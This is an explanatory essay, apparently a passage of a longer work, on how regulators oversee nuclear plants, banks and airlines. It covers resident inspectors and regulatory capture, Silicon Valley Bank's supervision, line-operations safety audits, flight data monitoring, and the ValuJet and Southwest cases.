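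Barr identified two supervisory failures, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement of the results. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and when they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to get them fixed. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, while supervisors continued to rate its management satisfactory. In late 2021 they criticised its planning for meeting withdrawals and its tests of how it would cope in a crisis, but still rated its ability to meet withdrawals satisfactory. In three successive years they noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower the related rating when the bank failed. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

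Failing to see a problem and failing to act on it call for different remedies. Better data, more specialists or a newcomer who asks naive questions can help supervisors see a problem. Once they have seen it, they need a deadline for the bank to fix it, a penalty for missing that deadline, and superiors who will back them. Silicon Valley Bank already had 31 findings against it, and another examiner might only have added one more. Some staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. The 2001 decision on Davis-Besse was also a failure to act, whereas the earlier response to the photograph of the lid was a failure to see the problem.

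### Does living with the industry capture the inspector?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because inspectors who spend their days at one company may come to like its staff, adopt its view of what is normal, or avoid quarrels that would make their work unpleasant. A congressional committee raised this objection before the resident programme was fully under way. It expected so much contact to lead naturally to "less than total objectivity", even in honest inspectors.

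The NRC responded with strict social rules. Residents could not carpool with plant employees, ride some plants' buses, or attend company-sponsored social events. The rules also applied to their families, and following them could be lonely in a small town where the plant was the main employer. Supervisors called residents almost daily and listened for phrases such as "my licensee".

The 1974 trial produced no clear sign of capture, and by 1980 most NRC staff still saw none, though a few thought that residents cited fewer violations than regional inspectors did. Greher and colleagues could not tell whether fewer citations would mean that residents were overlooking violations or persuading plants to commit fewer, an ambiguity that also affects counts of pilots' reports.

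Rotation is the best-known remedy. The NRC at first limited residents to between three and five years at one site, and later raised the limit to seven. Moving inspectors breaks up friendships and brings in someone with a fresh view of the plant, but it also loses the plant knowledge that is the main reason to have residents. Moves can be hard on families too. Early residents lost an average of $5,000 on a move, and one lost $14,000. The NRC has published no comparison showing that inspectors become more lenient after a particular number of years, so the limit has always rested on judgement.

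Outside teams offer a more direct test of inspectors' objectivity, because two sets of inspectors can look at the same organisation. The NRC once had teams from headquarters repeat an inspection procedure with larger samples at five plants, one in each region. Their results agreed with the regional inspectors' results for that procedure, but the teams had not yet tried to measure objectivity. Residents must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, according to the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*.

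Better evidence comes from banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule, so that neither the bank nor the supervisors choose who comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and a colleague, found that federal supervisors lowered these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state ones. More lenient state supervision also went with more bank failures. This suggests that a second examiner with a different employer can reveal leniency that would otherwise make a bank look healthy. The paper found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were seeking jobs at the banks, and it does not prove capture through personal ties.

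Inspectors report to the regulator, so the company they inspect doesn't control their careers. A resident inspector's supervisor works at the regional office and must visit at least one of the sites in his charge each quarter and assess each inspector's objectivity in writing every year. But the NRC also requires managers to ask plant executives whether they have had conflicts with inspectors, and it counts antagonism towards a plant, as well as partiality, as a loss of objectivity. Plants deserve protection from unfair inspectors, but an inspector who knows that her boss will ask the plant about her has a reason to let small arguments drop. The Federal Reserve went further after the financial crisis and moved important decisions about the largest banks from the regional reserve banks to a committee led from Washington, which distanced those decisions from the bankers but also from the examiners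 who knew each bank.

These remedies protect against an inspector's loyalty to one plant, but they might not have saved the lid at Davis-Besse. A new resident, a visitor from another plant or a supervisor in the regional office would have been trained by the same agency, which had believed since 1993 that a leak would be noticed in time. Catching a mistake that the regulator shares with the entire industry takes someone from outside both, or a habit of asking what the evidence would look like if the accepted view were wrong.

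### Fewer inspections from 2025

In September 2025 the NRC's commissioners raised the limit on a resident's stay at one site from seven years to ten because of a staff shortage (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Hanson, who voted for the change, pointed out that the old limit forced residents to move house at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners asked staff to assess how the change affected recruitment and retention, but not how it affected objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported on an investigation into the rules about residents' assignments and objectivity, which were already inconsistent before the change.

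Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025. That year the NRC gave itself two red ratings, its worst, one for residents' experience at other sites and one for completing its basic inspections. It blamed the government shutdown in the last quarter and expected both ratings to recover in 2026.

A larger change followed on 25 March 2026, when the commissioners voted to shrink the inspection programme that applies to every plant. Together with cuts made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, the changes reduce its hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps two residents. But the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explained that the NRC dropped five of their inspection procedures, moving the most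 important parts into others, and that residents will take on some work that regional teams used to do. Inspectors may work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, and they will record fewer green findings.

The NRC argued that plants have performed better since 2000 and that many inspections found very little. Better performance is a good reason to inspect less, but the scarcity of findings is a weaker one, because inspectors also found little at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the lid. If staff take a shortcut in 2% of operations, as in the earlier example, cutting the inspector's sample by 38%, from 50 operations to 31, would lower her chance of seeing it from 64% to about 47%. The actual loss could be smaller because NRC inspectors choose risky work instead of sampling at random, but it could be larger for a habit in work that nobody considers risky. Recording fewer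 green findings would also leave the NRC with less evidence about a plant's safety culture. According to the NRC staff paper behind the changes, plants must still correct every violation inspectors find. The paper also notes a formal objection from within the staff to the new way of screening findings.

Bank supervisors moved in the same direction. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to reserve formal criticism largely for violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and documents. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, argued that minor complaints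 about process had distracted examiners from serious risks. Silicon Valley Bank's case partly supports her argument, since a bank with 31 open findings may not know which ones threaten its survival. But its supervisors also waited too long for more evidence before acting on interest-rate risk, and a higher threshold for criticism could lengthen such delays.

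## From 1994: observers on normal flights and analysis of flight recorder data

Inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant see work that the records leave out, but people are more careful when an inspector is watching. Airlines had the same problem with pilots, because they learned how crews flew mainly from simulator sessions and *line checks*, in which an examiner rides on an ordinary flight and grades the crew. In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share work, speak up and check each other. Delta's managers wanted to know whether pilots did these things when nobody was grading them.

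Delta took the question to a research group at the University of Texas. The researchers worried that pilots would fly differently from usual if they thought this was another check. The pilots therefore received a letter saying that the observers were not examiners and that all data would go straight to the university. Within three months, observers had watched more than 450 scheduled flights from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit. Klinect, Murray and colleagues describe this project in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* as the forerunner of the method they went on to develop.

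Other airlines soon ordered similar audits. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, later endorsed the method and published a manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). Audits at more than ten airlines showed that crews worked together on ordinary flights quite differently from how training departments imagined.

### Threats, errors and undesired states

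In 1996, at Continental Airlines, the Texas researchers began recording what crews had to cope with and what they got wrong, as well as how well they worked together. They called the new version the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA. It rests on a model called *threat and error management*, which has three main terms:

- A *threat* is an event or someone else's mistake that the crew did not cause but must deal with, such as a thunderstorm or a fuel-loading error.
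- An *error* is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or their airline intended.
- An *undesired aircraft state* is a position, condition or attitude of the aircraft that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the margin of safety, such as an approach that is too fast.

Suppose a controller changes the landing runway at the last minute, which is a threat. The first officer then enters the wrong runway in the flight computer, which is an error. Unless the captain catches the error in time, the aircraft starts towards the wrong runway, which is an undesired state. Observers therefore record who noticed each error, and whether the crew caught it, made it worse or did nothing.

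ICAO sorts errors into five types: intentional non-compliance, procedural slips, miscommunication, lack of skill or knowledge, and poor operational decisions. The last type covers choices that needlessly add risk, such as flying an approach through known wind shear instead of going around. Compliance checks have no category for these choices because no rule governs them.

### How an audit works

An audit is voluntary, and the airline runs it or hires specialists to do so. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), an advisory circular, lists ten features that an audit should have:

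1. Observers ride only on regular scheduled flights, never on training flights or line checks.
2. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together.
3. Any crew may refuse an observer, who then tries another flight and asks no questions.
4. Observers record no names, flight numbers or dates, and the airline does not use the data for discipline.
5. The observation form covers flying conditions, what the crew did well and what it did badly.
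6. The observers are trained, mostly pilots, and trusted by their colleagues.
7. A secure repository, inside or outside the airline, holds the forms.
8. Representatives of the airline and the pilots check the raw data before anyone analyses it.
9. The analysis produces specific targets for improvement.
10. The airline tells its pilots the results and what it plans to change.

Half of these features exist to win the pilots' trust. At some airlines, management and the union each draw up a list of acceptable observers and choose people who appear on both. The FAA recommends drawing 10% to 20% of observers from outside the airline, because insiders often miss hazards they have grown used to. It advises waiting at least a year after a major accident before starting observations, because pilots would be too sensitive about being watched any sooner.

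In the cockpit, observers take brief notes and speak up only if they see serious and immediate danger. They complete the form afterwards, which can take three or four hours. If the crew asks how it did, they politely decline to say.

### One flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles

ICAO's manual includes a sample completed form for a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The captain had 35 years of airline experience. The first officer, who was flying, had five, but only a month on the 757. They left late, and the captain seemed rushed.

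The observer recorded four threats. Construction had closed the last 2,000 feet of the departure runway, and the captain did not mention it in his briefing, so the crew had no plan for an aborted takeoff on the shortened runway. The observer marked this threat as mismanaged. The other three came near Los Angeles: a late change of runway, a controller's offer to let the crew choose between the two runways, and heavy traffic. The crew handled all of them well. The observer also coded five errors:

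| Error | Type | Crew's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer did not set the takeoff speed markers | Procedural | None | Led to a further error |
| First officer skipped the checklist item that should have revealed this | Procedural | None | No consequence |
| First officer called for the flaps to come up too early | Procedural | Captain waited for the right speed | No consequence |
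| Both pilots repeatedly failed to cross-check altitude changes | Intentional non-compliance | None | No consequence |
| First officer let the aircraft drift left on final approach | Proficiency | Tried to correct it | Landed left of the centreline, an undesired state |

The observer also graded the crew's planning and monitoring from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding) and wrote a narrative of the flight. The crew got a 1 for planning for problems before departure and a 4 for the approach briefing. A single grade for the flight would have hidden this difference.

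The label "intentional" can be uncertain, as the fourth error shows. An observer can see that two pilots fail to cross-check an altitude, but not why. In this case the observer inferred intent partly because the pilots made the same omission several times. The codebook has separate codes for deliberate and accidental versions of many omissions, including this one, so any count of deliberate rule-breaking depends on such judgements.

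An analyst then checks the codes against the narrative and corrects any that don't match. Next, a roundtable of people who know each fleet compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals. If an observer recorded an error because the crew omitted a callout that the airline never required, the roundtable deletes it.

This second check keeps the data fair, but it can also remove evidence of a real hazard. If an observer had noted that pilots at SK Travel ran through checklists silently, a roundtable might have deleted the note because the manual did not forbid the habit. The observer could still have coded it as a poor operational decision if he had thought it risky.

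### What observers found

The airline receives a report of about 60 pages that compares its fleets with one another and the airline with others, plus the narratives and a log of every threat and error. The report is meant to show whether a problem lies with particular crews or with the procedure. If 5% of crews omit a callout, the FAA suggests looking at those crews, but if 50% do, the problem is probably the callout itself.

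Between 1996 and 1998, observers joined 100 flights at an airline that had adopted the method early. According to ICAO, they recorded errors on 74% of the flights, and 85% of the errors had no consequence. ICAO took this as a sign that aviation's defences are strong and that pilots develop their own ways of managing errors. But crews caught only 15% of their errors in 1996, and still only 55% in 1998, after retraining. Many errors must therefore have done no harm although nobody noticed them or acted on them. This is reassuring about the aircraft and its other protections, but practical drift also begins with harmless errors that go unnoticed or uncorrected.

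The same airline found in 1996 that 34.2% of approaches failed at least one of its criteria for a stable approach. It set up a committee to address this, set defined tolerances in place of an ideal that crews could not meet, and changed its training. By 1998 the share had fallen to 13.1%, even though the audit's criteria had become stricter. Checklist errors fell from 25% to 15% after a similar review. At Continental, a pilot training manager reported that non-conforming approaches fell by 70% between the 1996 and 2000 audits. Neither airline had a comparison group, so other changes during those years may have contributed.

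Results vary widely between airlines. In 2009, observers at IranAir recorded errors on 94% of flights, and as many as 20 on one flight, according to a paper by the airline's staff cited in Darby's *Drawing the Line* (2012). A second audit showed improvement in every category. But some of IranAir's fleets may have had as few as ten observations in each audit, and ICAO advises treating results from fewer than 25 crews as case studies.

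Even the recommended 50 flights per fleet give only a rough estimate. If observers see 8 unstable approaches in 50 flights, or 16%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 29%. In an FAA example, an airline cuts unstable approaches from 16% to 12% in three years and concludes that its changes worked. With 300 flights in each audit, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

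The researchers also pooled results from many airlines in an archive, which grew from just over 2,000 flights at eight airlines in early 2002 to over 4,000 flights at about 20 airlines within five years. The NTSB's figure that 49% of flights included an intentional departure from procedure also came from LOSA. A flight counted if it had at least one such departure, so the figure does not mean that half of all errors were deliberate.

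The link that the NTSB noted between deliberate departures from procedure and further errors could have several explanations. A skipped check may let a later mistake through. Careless crews may both skip checks and make other mistakes, in which case enforcing the checks would not make them much safer. An observer who has already seen a crew break a rule may also look harder for its next mistake. The explanation matters a great deal for choosing a remedy but less for detection, because a deliberate omission is a useful warning about the rest of the flight even if it causes nothing.

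### A merged airline in Australia

Regional Express was a good candidate for an audit. It was formed from two regional airlines, Hazelton and Kendell, after their parent company collapsed in September 2001. The two airlines flew the same types of aircraft but used different procedures, and the Australian regulator made them operate separately until they agreed on a common set. Their crews began flying together in November 2003. Managers suspected that crews still had old habits that ordinary checks would not reveal.

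The airline then ran an audit, which its safety manager described in *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* (Eames-Brown, 2007). Six observers, two of them from outside the airline, trained for five days and made trial flights. In April and May 2005 they watched 30 crews on 57 flights through 26 airports. Every flight involved at least one threat, and the average was 4.9. Air traffic control difficulties and bad weather each affected 54% of flights, and ground handling problems affected 46%. Of the threats that arose within the airline, 72% came before takeoff, when crews were also preparing the aircraft.

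Observers also interviewed pilots during quiet parts of the flight, asking what was likely to cause the airline's next accident and how normal flying differed from training. Of the 30 crews, 23 answered. Crews may admit in conversation to a habit they would not show an observer.

Afterwards the airline reviewed its training and checking, built a database to compare the results of pilots' checks, and introduced targeted remedial training. There is no public information on whether the two groups still flew differently. The published study gives detailed figures for threats, but the figures for errors and deliberate non-compliance went to the airline in a confidential report. The comparison with other airlines was also imperfect, because the other airlines all flew larger jets.

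### What the recorder adds

An audit samples a few dozen flights per fleet every few years, while flight recorders run on every flight. In *flight data monitoring*, which American airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely collects the recorded data and looks for problems before they lead to an accident. A quick access recorder stores measurements on a disk or card that staff can easily remove. Software then compares the measurements with set limits and flags any value outside them, called an *exceedance*.

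The criteria for a stable approach on ICAO's sample form show how such limits work. At 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet above the airfield, the observer checks five things:

- The speed is no more than 5 knots below the target or 15 above it.
- The aircraft is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute.
- The engines are producing power.
- The wheels and flaps are set for landing.
- The aircraft is on the correct path.

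Software can apply much the same test to every recorded landing. If exceedances cluster at one airport, the airline can check whether the approach there is badly designed. It can also see within weeks whether a new procedure is working, instead of waiting three years for another audit.

A flight data recorder misses most of the interaction between pilots. On the Pittsburgh flight, it would have shown neither the missing briefing about the runway nor the unchecked altitudes, because neither made the aircraft do anything unusual. It would also have missed the early call for flaps, because the captain waited to extend them. An observer sees all of these, as well as the interruptions and time pressure that may explain them. But an observer may miss a brief deviation that the recorder catches, and will probably never be aboard for a rare one. Pilots can add what they were thinking through a confidential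 reporting scheme such as ASAP.

Monitoring also finds only what someone has told the software to look for, and nobody had searched the Gulfstream's recorder for skipped control tests before the crash. Observers are a good source of ideas about what to search for. But no observer programme could have covered the 144,000 flights that the industry later searched for the same omission, and an audit could not have been anonymous at a company with two pilots.

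Cost has kept many smaller airlines from analysing recorder data. Eames-Brown wrote that regional carriers rarely had the resources for it, and ICAO also blamed legal and cultural obstacles. Pilots have reason to worry that recorded lapses will be used against them. In the United States, a federal rule has since 2001 barred the FAA from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. As with confidential reports, protection is therefore weakest for the deliberate shortcuts that a regulator would most like to know about. Airlines give the FAA combined figures, while the detailed data normally stays with a small group in the safety department.

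### Do crews behave for the observer?

Crews know they are being watched, so anything they do well might be a performance. The FAA calls this "angel" performance and warns that pilots will resort to it if they think managers are spying on them. The promises about anonymity and discipline are meant to prevent this. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot who had been disciplined for anything observers saw on more than 2,200 audited flights.

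The best evidence that crews did not simply hide their usual practice from observers is that crews on half of the audited flights deliberately departed from procedure in front of one. They would hardly have done so in a line check. Some may have stopped thinking of the habit as a violation, but an audit is meant to find such habits. Observers also miss some errors, so their counts are better read as a minimum, and it is not known how much higher the true figures are.

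Flight recorders also cover flights without an observer, so their data can partly test whether crews fly differently when observed. At the airline that cut its unstable approaches between 1996 and 1998, the recorders showed a similar decline, according to ICAO, which suggests that crews were not improving only for the observers. But this may not hold for checklist use, because a pilot can easily read a checklist aloud for one flight, while an unstable approach is hard to avoid just because an observer is present. A stronger test would compare recorder data from the same crews with and without an observer, but this is difficult when the observers' forms carry no names, dates or flight numbers.

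Crews who refuse to be observed distort the archive less than airlines that are not audited. Klinect and colleagues reported few or no refusals in most audits, and advised suspending the project if there were many. If 5% of crews refused, and all of them would have deliberately broken a rule, the 49% in the archive would rise only to about 52%. But a union can stop an entire audit, and the audit developers' company will not work for an airline that has no signed agreement with its pilots. Airlines where pilots and managers distrust each other are therefore less likely to appear in the archive, although unsafe habits may be hardest to raise there.

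### Learning from flights that go well

Audits were meant from the start to record what crews do well, as well as their failures. On the Pittsburgh flight, the observer described how the captain reprogrammed the computer after the late runway change and told the first officer to concentrate on flying. An airline can use such an account in training. The FAA also wants airlines to collect the shortcuts that experienced pilots have worked out, pass on the good ones and correct those that rest on a false assumption about safety.

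The approach has spread beyond pilots. One major airline began adapting it for flight dispatchers in 2002, and an ICAO group developed a version for air traffic control, the Normal Operations Safety Survey. More recently, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, has promoted the wider idea as Learning From All Operations. It is appealing because uneventful flights vastly outnumber accidents and contain far more examples of people coping with trouble. But a flight can also end safely by luck. Space shuttles returned from successful missions with damaged O-rings, and NASA wrongly took those successes as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Observers therefore need to record which protection worked, not just that the flight ended safely.

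### What the regulator gets to see

The main drawback for a regulator is that the airline owns the findings. The FAA neither approves nor monitors these audits, and an airline does not have to show it the results. An airline could therefore learn that half of its crews skip a check without acting on it or telling anyone. The error figures from the Regional Express audit in Australia stayed private even though public money paid for it.

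Giving the regulator the individual forms would probably end the candour that makes them useful, just as disputes over discipline drove pilots out of ASAP. The regulator can instead ask whether the airline watches its own normal flights, which problems it found, what it changed, and whether a second audit showed any improvement. The answers would show how the airline manages its risks and needn't identify the pilots.

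## From 1996: judging an airline's safety system instead of single items

The FAA started examining how airlines manage their own risks after a crash at ValuJet, an airline it had been inspecting about three times every two days. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. ValuJet was a young, fast-growing airline that paid other companies to do its major overhauls. One of them, SabreTech, had removed old oxygen generators from ValuJet aircraft. These canisters supply passengers' masks in an emergency and get very hot when activated. A SabreTech clerk boxed them and sent them to ValuJet as company freight, and at least one went off in the hold.

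SabreTech's mechanics should have put a safety cap on each generator's firing mechanism. They had no caps, but the signed work cards showed the caps as fitted. The clerk did not know the boxes held anything dangerous, and no SabreTech procedure required anyone to tell him. ValuJet was not allowed to carry hazardous cargo, but neither company had explained this to SabreTech's staff.

### What 1,471 inspections missed

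NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) counted 1,471 maintenance-related FAA inspections of ValuJet between October 1993, when the airline got its licence, and the crash. But the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for ValuJet never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He began one in January 1996 and left after about three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. FAA teams also made two special inspections of the whole airline before 1996 but visited none of the contractors that did its overhauls. More inspections of the same kind would not have helped, because inspectors were inspecting the wrong places.

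Many of the findings were about paperwork. In 1995, a national team made 43 findings on maintenance and airworthiness, some about forms without form numbers and a document without the FAA's stamp of acceptance. ValuJet answered every finding, and all but two were closed by the deadline. ValuJet's audit of SabreTech in February 1996 was no more revealing. The auditors noted a certificate that the public could not see and spray bottles without proper labels. Their checklist covered shipping and scrapped parts, but they did not discover that the shipping department had no system for identifying hazardous goods.

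FAA headquarters did put the records together, in a summary dated 14 February 1996. It counted 46 violations by ValuJet since 1993, 20 of them still open. In most months, the airline's figures had crossed a warning threshold in the FAA's analysis software. The summary also criticised the FAA, whose inspectors had examined ValuJet's manuals and procedures only six times in two years and its structural inspection programme not at all. It recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to qualify for its licence again. The Atlanta office that oversaw ValuJet did not see the summary until after the crash, although a headquarters employee had passed on the main concerns. A senior official testified that he had never heard of the summary, but the manager responsible for it said he had personally delivered a copy to that official.

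The Atlanta office was already worried, and on 22 February it began a 120-day intensive inspection. A week later it restricted ValuJet to its existing aircraft and airports. In the first week of the inspection, ValuJet's maintenance delays rose from about 44 a week in January to 132, and its postponed repairs rose from 12 a day to 58. It is more likely that staff began to record or act on faults they had previously let pass than that the aircraft deteriorated that fast. By 1 May inspectors had made 306 more inspections, but none at a contractor that did ValuJet's overhauls.

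Too few people were doing this work. The Atlanta office's manager had asked for more inspectors. The FAA refused because its staffing model, which did not account for an airline's rapid growth, indicated that his office might already have too many. A separate FAA inspector visited SabreTech every week to ten days, but he was also responsible for 30 other companies. If he found a fault at SabreTech, the FAA's database did not necessarily link it to the airline whose aircraft the company was repairing.

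After the crash, five inspectors spent five days at SabreTech. They found parts that had been removed but not tagged, no formal training programme for mechanics, and staff who approved work on DC-9s without training on the aircraft's systems. ValuJet stopped flying on 18 June under an agreement with the FAA, and returned in September as a smaller airline. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), the FAA's head said that four weeks of intensified inspections had equalled four years of ordinary ones. The FAA concluded that ValuJet had not shown it had an effective system for controlling its maintenance.

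### Would this process catch the error?

The FAA's inspections of ValuJet were typical of the time. FAA inspectors reported no problem in 96% of their inspections in fiscal years 1990 to 1996, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999). Many of those inspections may have turned up no problem, but 70% of inspectors did not record every violation they found in 1996. Some preferred to settle matters informally with the airline, and others found the paperwork too burdensome.

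On 1 October 1998 the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) at the ten largest passenger airlines. Its principles came from the nuclear industry. ATOS divided an airline into seven systems, such as flight operations and manuals, and divided those systems into 79 elements, such as aircraft dispatch. For each element, a team of inspectors first judged the design of the airline's process, and individual inspectors then observed whether staff followed it.

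The teams looked for six features in the design. ATOS came too late for ValuJet, but the disposal of oxygen generators shows what each feature means:

- **Responsibility:** who decides what happens to a generator after a mechanic removes it?
- **Authority:** who can change the procedure?
- **Procedures:** do written instructions explain how to make the generator safe?
- **Controls:** what would stop someone from signing for a cap that nobody has fitted?
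- **Process measurement:** does anyone check how often the procedure goes wrong?
- **Interfaces:** how does the mechanic tell the shipping clerk what is in the box?

An inspector who checked the work cards would have found them signed. But SabreTech had no good answer to the question about the shipping clerk, and an inspector could have discovered that in any week of the year. A missing control is easier to find than the errors it lets through, because an inspector could have seen the uncapped generators only while they were lying around.

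Under ATOS, risk scores also guided where inspectors went. Before an annual planning meeting, the principal inspectors scored the airline on indicators such as staff turnover, past violations, fleet age and use of outside maintenance. Each element had a standard frequency of one, two or four inspections a year, which the scores raised or lowered. In a hypothetical case, concern about contractors might raise an element from two inspections to four, while a good record might cut it to one, the minimum. ValuJet's contractors would have counted against it. But like the NRC's risk-based samples, the scores were unlikely to lead inspectors to a danger that nobody suspected.

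In the mid-2010s the FAA replaced ATOS with the Safety Assurance System, which also covers charter operators and repair stations. Inspectors still assess design and performance separately and use risk scores to plan their work.

### What reviewers found wrong with ATOS

The FAA had given itself seven months to turn the idea into a working system. One group of inspectors found that the new checklists left out 296 of about 2,300 applicable legal requirements. GAO did not verify the full count, but it checked a sample and confirmed that important requirements were missing. The checklists did not cover the rules on training airline staff to handle hazardous materials, even though ValuJet's crash was one of the reasons for the reform. The risk scores were also questionable because they gave more weight to screening, boarding and briefing passengers than to cockpit procedures, and the FAA had neither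 validated the weights nor discussed them with airlines' safety officials.

Inspectors recorded results in a form that hid trends. They answered many questions with a single yes or no after several observations, so an airline that failed one observation in ten got the same "no" as one that failed one in a hundred. They also chose how many observations to make, and four inspectors doing the same type of inspection made from 2 to 12. Halfway through the first fiscal year, inspectors had completed fewer than 60 of about 5,400 planned inspections.

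Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Air Transportation Oversight System* (2002) described many of the same problems. One question was whether all the maintenance records an inspector had seen complied with the airworthiness procedures, although there were thousands of records and requirements. More than half the inspectors interviewed did not understand the questions they had to answer. At one airline's maintenance base, inspectors noticed loose bolts running through the wing into the fuel tank on two DC-10s. They could not enter the finding in the database because nobody had assigned them to inspect those aircraft, so analysts could not use it to check whether the whole fleet had the same fault.

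These reviewers thought the idea was sound and blamed the FAA's execution, but some of the difficulty comes from the idea itself. Judging whether a process would catch an error requires imagining how the process might fail, whereas spotting a missing label only requires knowing the rule. Many inspectors had little training in this kind of judgment. ATOS also spread slowly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) found that it covered 16 airlines, while the FAA used other methods for 99 more, which had carried about 200 million passengers in 2004.

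### Southwest's missed inspections, 2007

Southwest Airlines had been under ATOS since the program began. The FAA required it to inspect its older Boeing 737s regularly for fuselage cracks, under an order issued after part of an Aloha Airlines 737's fuselage tore away in flight in 1988, killing one person. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, and it told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA the next day. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure that it did. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) found that the inspector instead encouraged the airline to make a *voluntary disclosure*.

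Under this scheme, an airline that reports its own violation can avoid a penalty if it fixes the underlying problem. The scheme has the same aim as pilots' confidential reports, but it protects the company. The FAA accepted Southwest's disclosure on 19 March, and Southwest stated that it was now complying. But in the eight days after Southwest first told the inspector, the affected aircraft made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of them landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When it did inspect them, it found cracks in five. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the 46 aircraft had made more than 60,000 flights in violation of the order before Southwest reported the problem.

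Two FAA inspectors and officials at Southwest said that the principal inspector had knowingly let the aircraft keep flying. He could accept and close a disclosure alone, and his manager did not know how serious this one was. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA on such matters had recently been an FAA inspector reporting to the principal inspector, and had moved between the two jobs in two weeks. The DOT Office of Inspector General called the office's relationship with Southwest "overly collaborative", but it was close to regulatory capture. The FAA had already accepted several disclosures from Southwest about violated safety orders, which should have been a warning, yet it kept accepting remedies that did not work. Southwest violated four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008, and five of those violations came in 2008, after the case of the 46 aircraft.

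ATOS included an inspection of the airline's process for tracking safety orders, which was designed to find this kind of weakness. The FAA had not done this inspection at Southwest since 1999, and it had also left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years. One of the two inspectors had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance in 2003, and from 2006 he urged the FAA to review the whole system, but the FAA began the review only after the case became public. Nationally, inspectors had failed to complete 26% of planned ATOS inspections, according to a 2005 audit, and more than half of the missed inspections were in areas the FAA had identified as risky.

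By April 2007 the FAA's internal reviews had found that the principal inspector was complicit. The agency transferred him to another office but took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. One of the inspectors who had complained became the subject of an anonymous, unspecific complaint himself, and the FAA then took him off oversight work for five months. Nobody ever substantiated that complaint. The office's manager said the principal inspector had indicated that it came from someone at Southwest.

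The two inspectors took their case to Congress and testified at a House hearing on 3 April 2008. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine and was auditing other airlines, and that Southwest, Delta, American and United had grounded hundreds of aircraft for inspection. Nextgov's *IG* (2008) reported that the inspector general, Calvin Scovel, told the committee that the FAA relied too heavily on disclosures by airlines and was too lenient. He wanted a second official to approve each disclosure, and inspectors to check that an earlier remedy had worked before accepting another report of the same violation. He did not ask the FAA to stop accepting disclosures.

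The FAA agreed to most of his eight recommendations but refused to rotate supervisors the way the NRC had rotated its resident inspectors. It agreed only in part to create an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. Yet the case had depended on such concerns. Southwest disclosed the missed inspections to the FAA, but it was the two inspectors who revealed that the aircraft had continued to fly.

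### Airlines that assess their own risks

In 2015 the FAA extended the idea behind ATOS. A rule that took effect on 9 March gave airlines three years to set up a *safety management system*, a documented process for finding, assessing and reducing their own risks. Each airline must make a senior executive accountable for the system, check that its remedies work, train its staff and let employees report hazards confidentially. It can draw on sources such as flight recorder data and observers' reports. Inspectors then judge whether the whole process works.

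Deciding how serious a hazard is is the critical step. An airline usually rates each hazard by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It must reduce a high risk before continuing, but it may accept a low one. If it rates a risk too low, a dangerous practice can therefore look acceptable even with all the paperwork in order. NASA's reviews made damaged O-rings look acceptable in much the same way.

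A June 2015 policy also changed how the FAA responds to violations. When a violation results from a simple mistake, a flawed procedure, or a lack of skill or understanding, inspectors first try to correct it without a fine, for example through training or a change of procedure. The FAA reserves penalties for deliberate or reckless conduct, and for companies and people who are unwilling or unable to comply.

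One argument for both changes is that FAA inspectors can watch only a tiny part of the work. In 2002 there were about 3,300 of them for 139 airlines, 5,200 repair stations and 7,600 commercial aircraft. An airline's own staff see far more and, as with confidential reports, have more reason to speak up if no fine follows. The accident record is consistent with this view, but it is weak evidence for the effect of the rule or the policy. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident to a passenger flight under the FAA's main airline rules killed more than one person, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment also improved, and the record was already very good before 2015.

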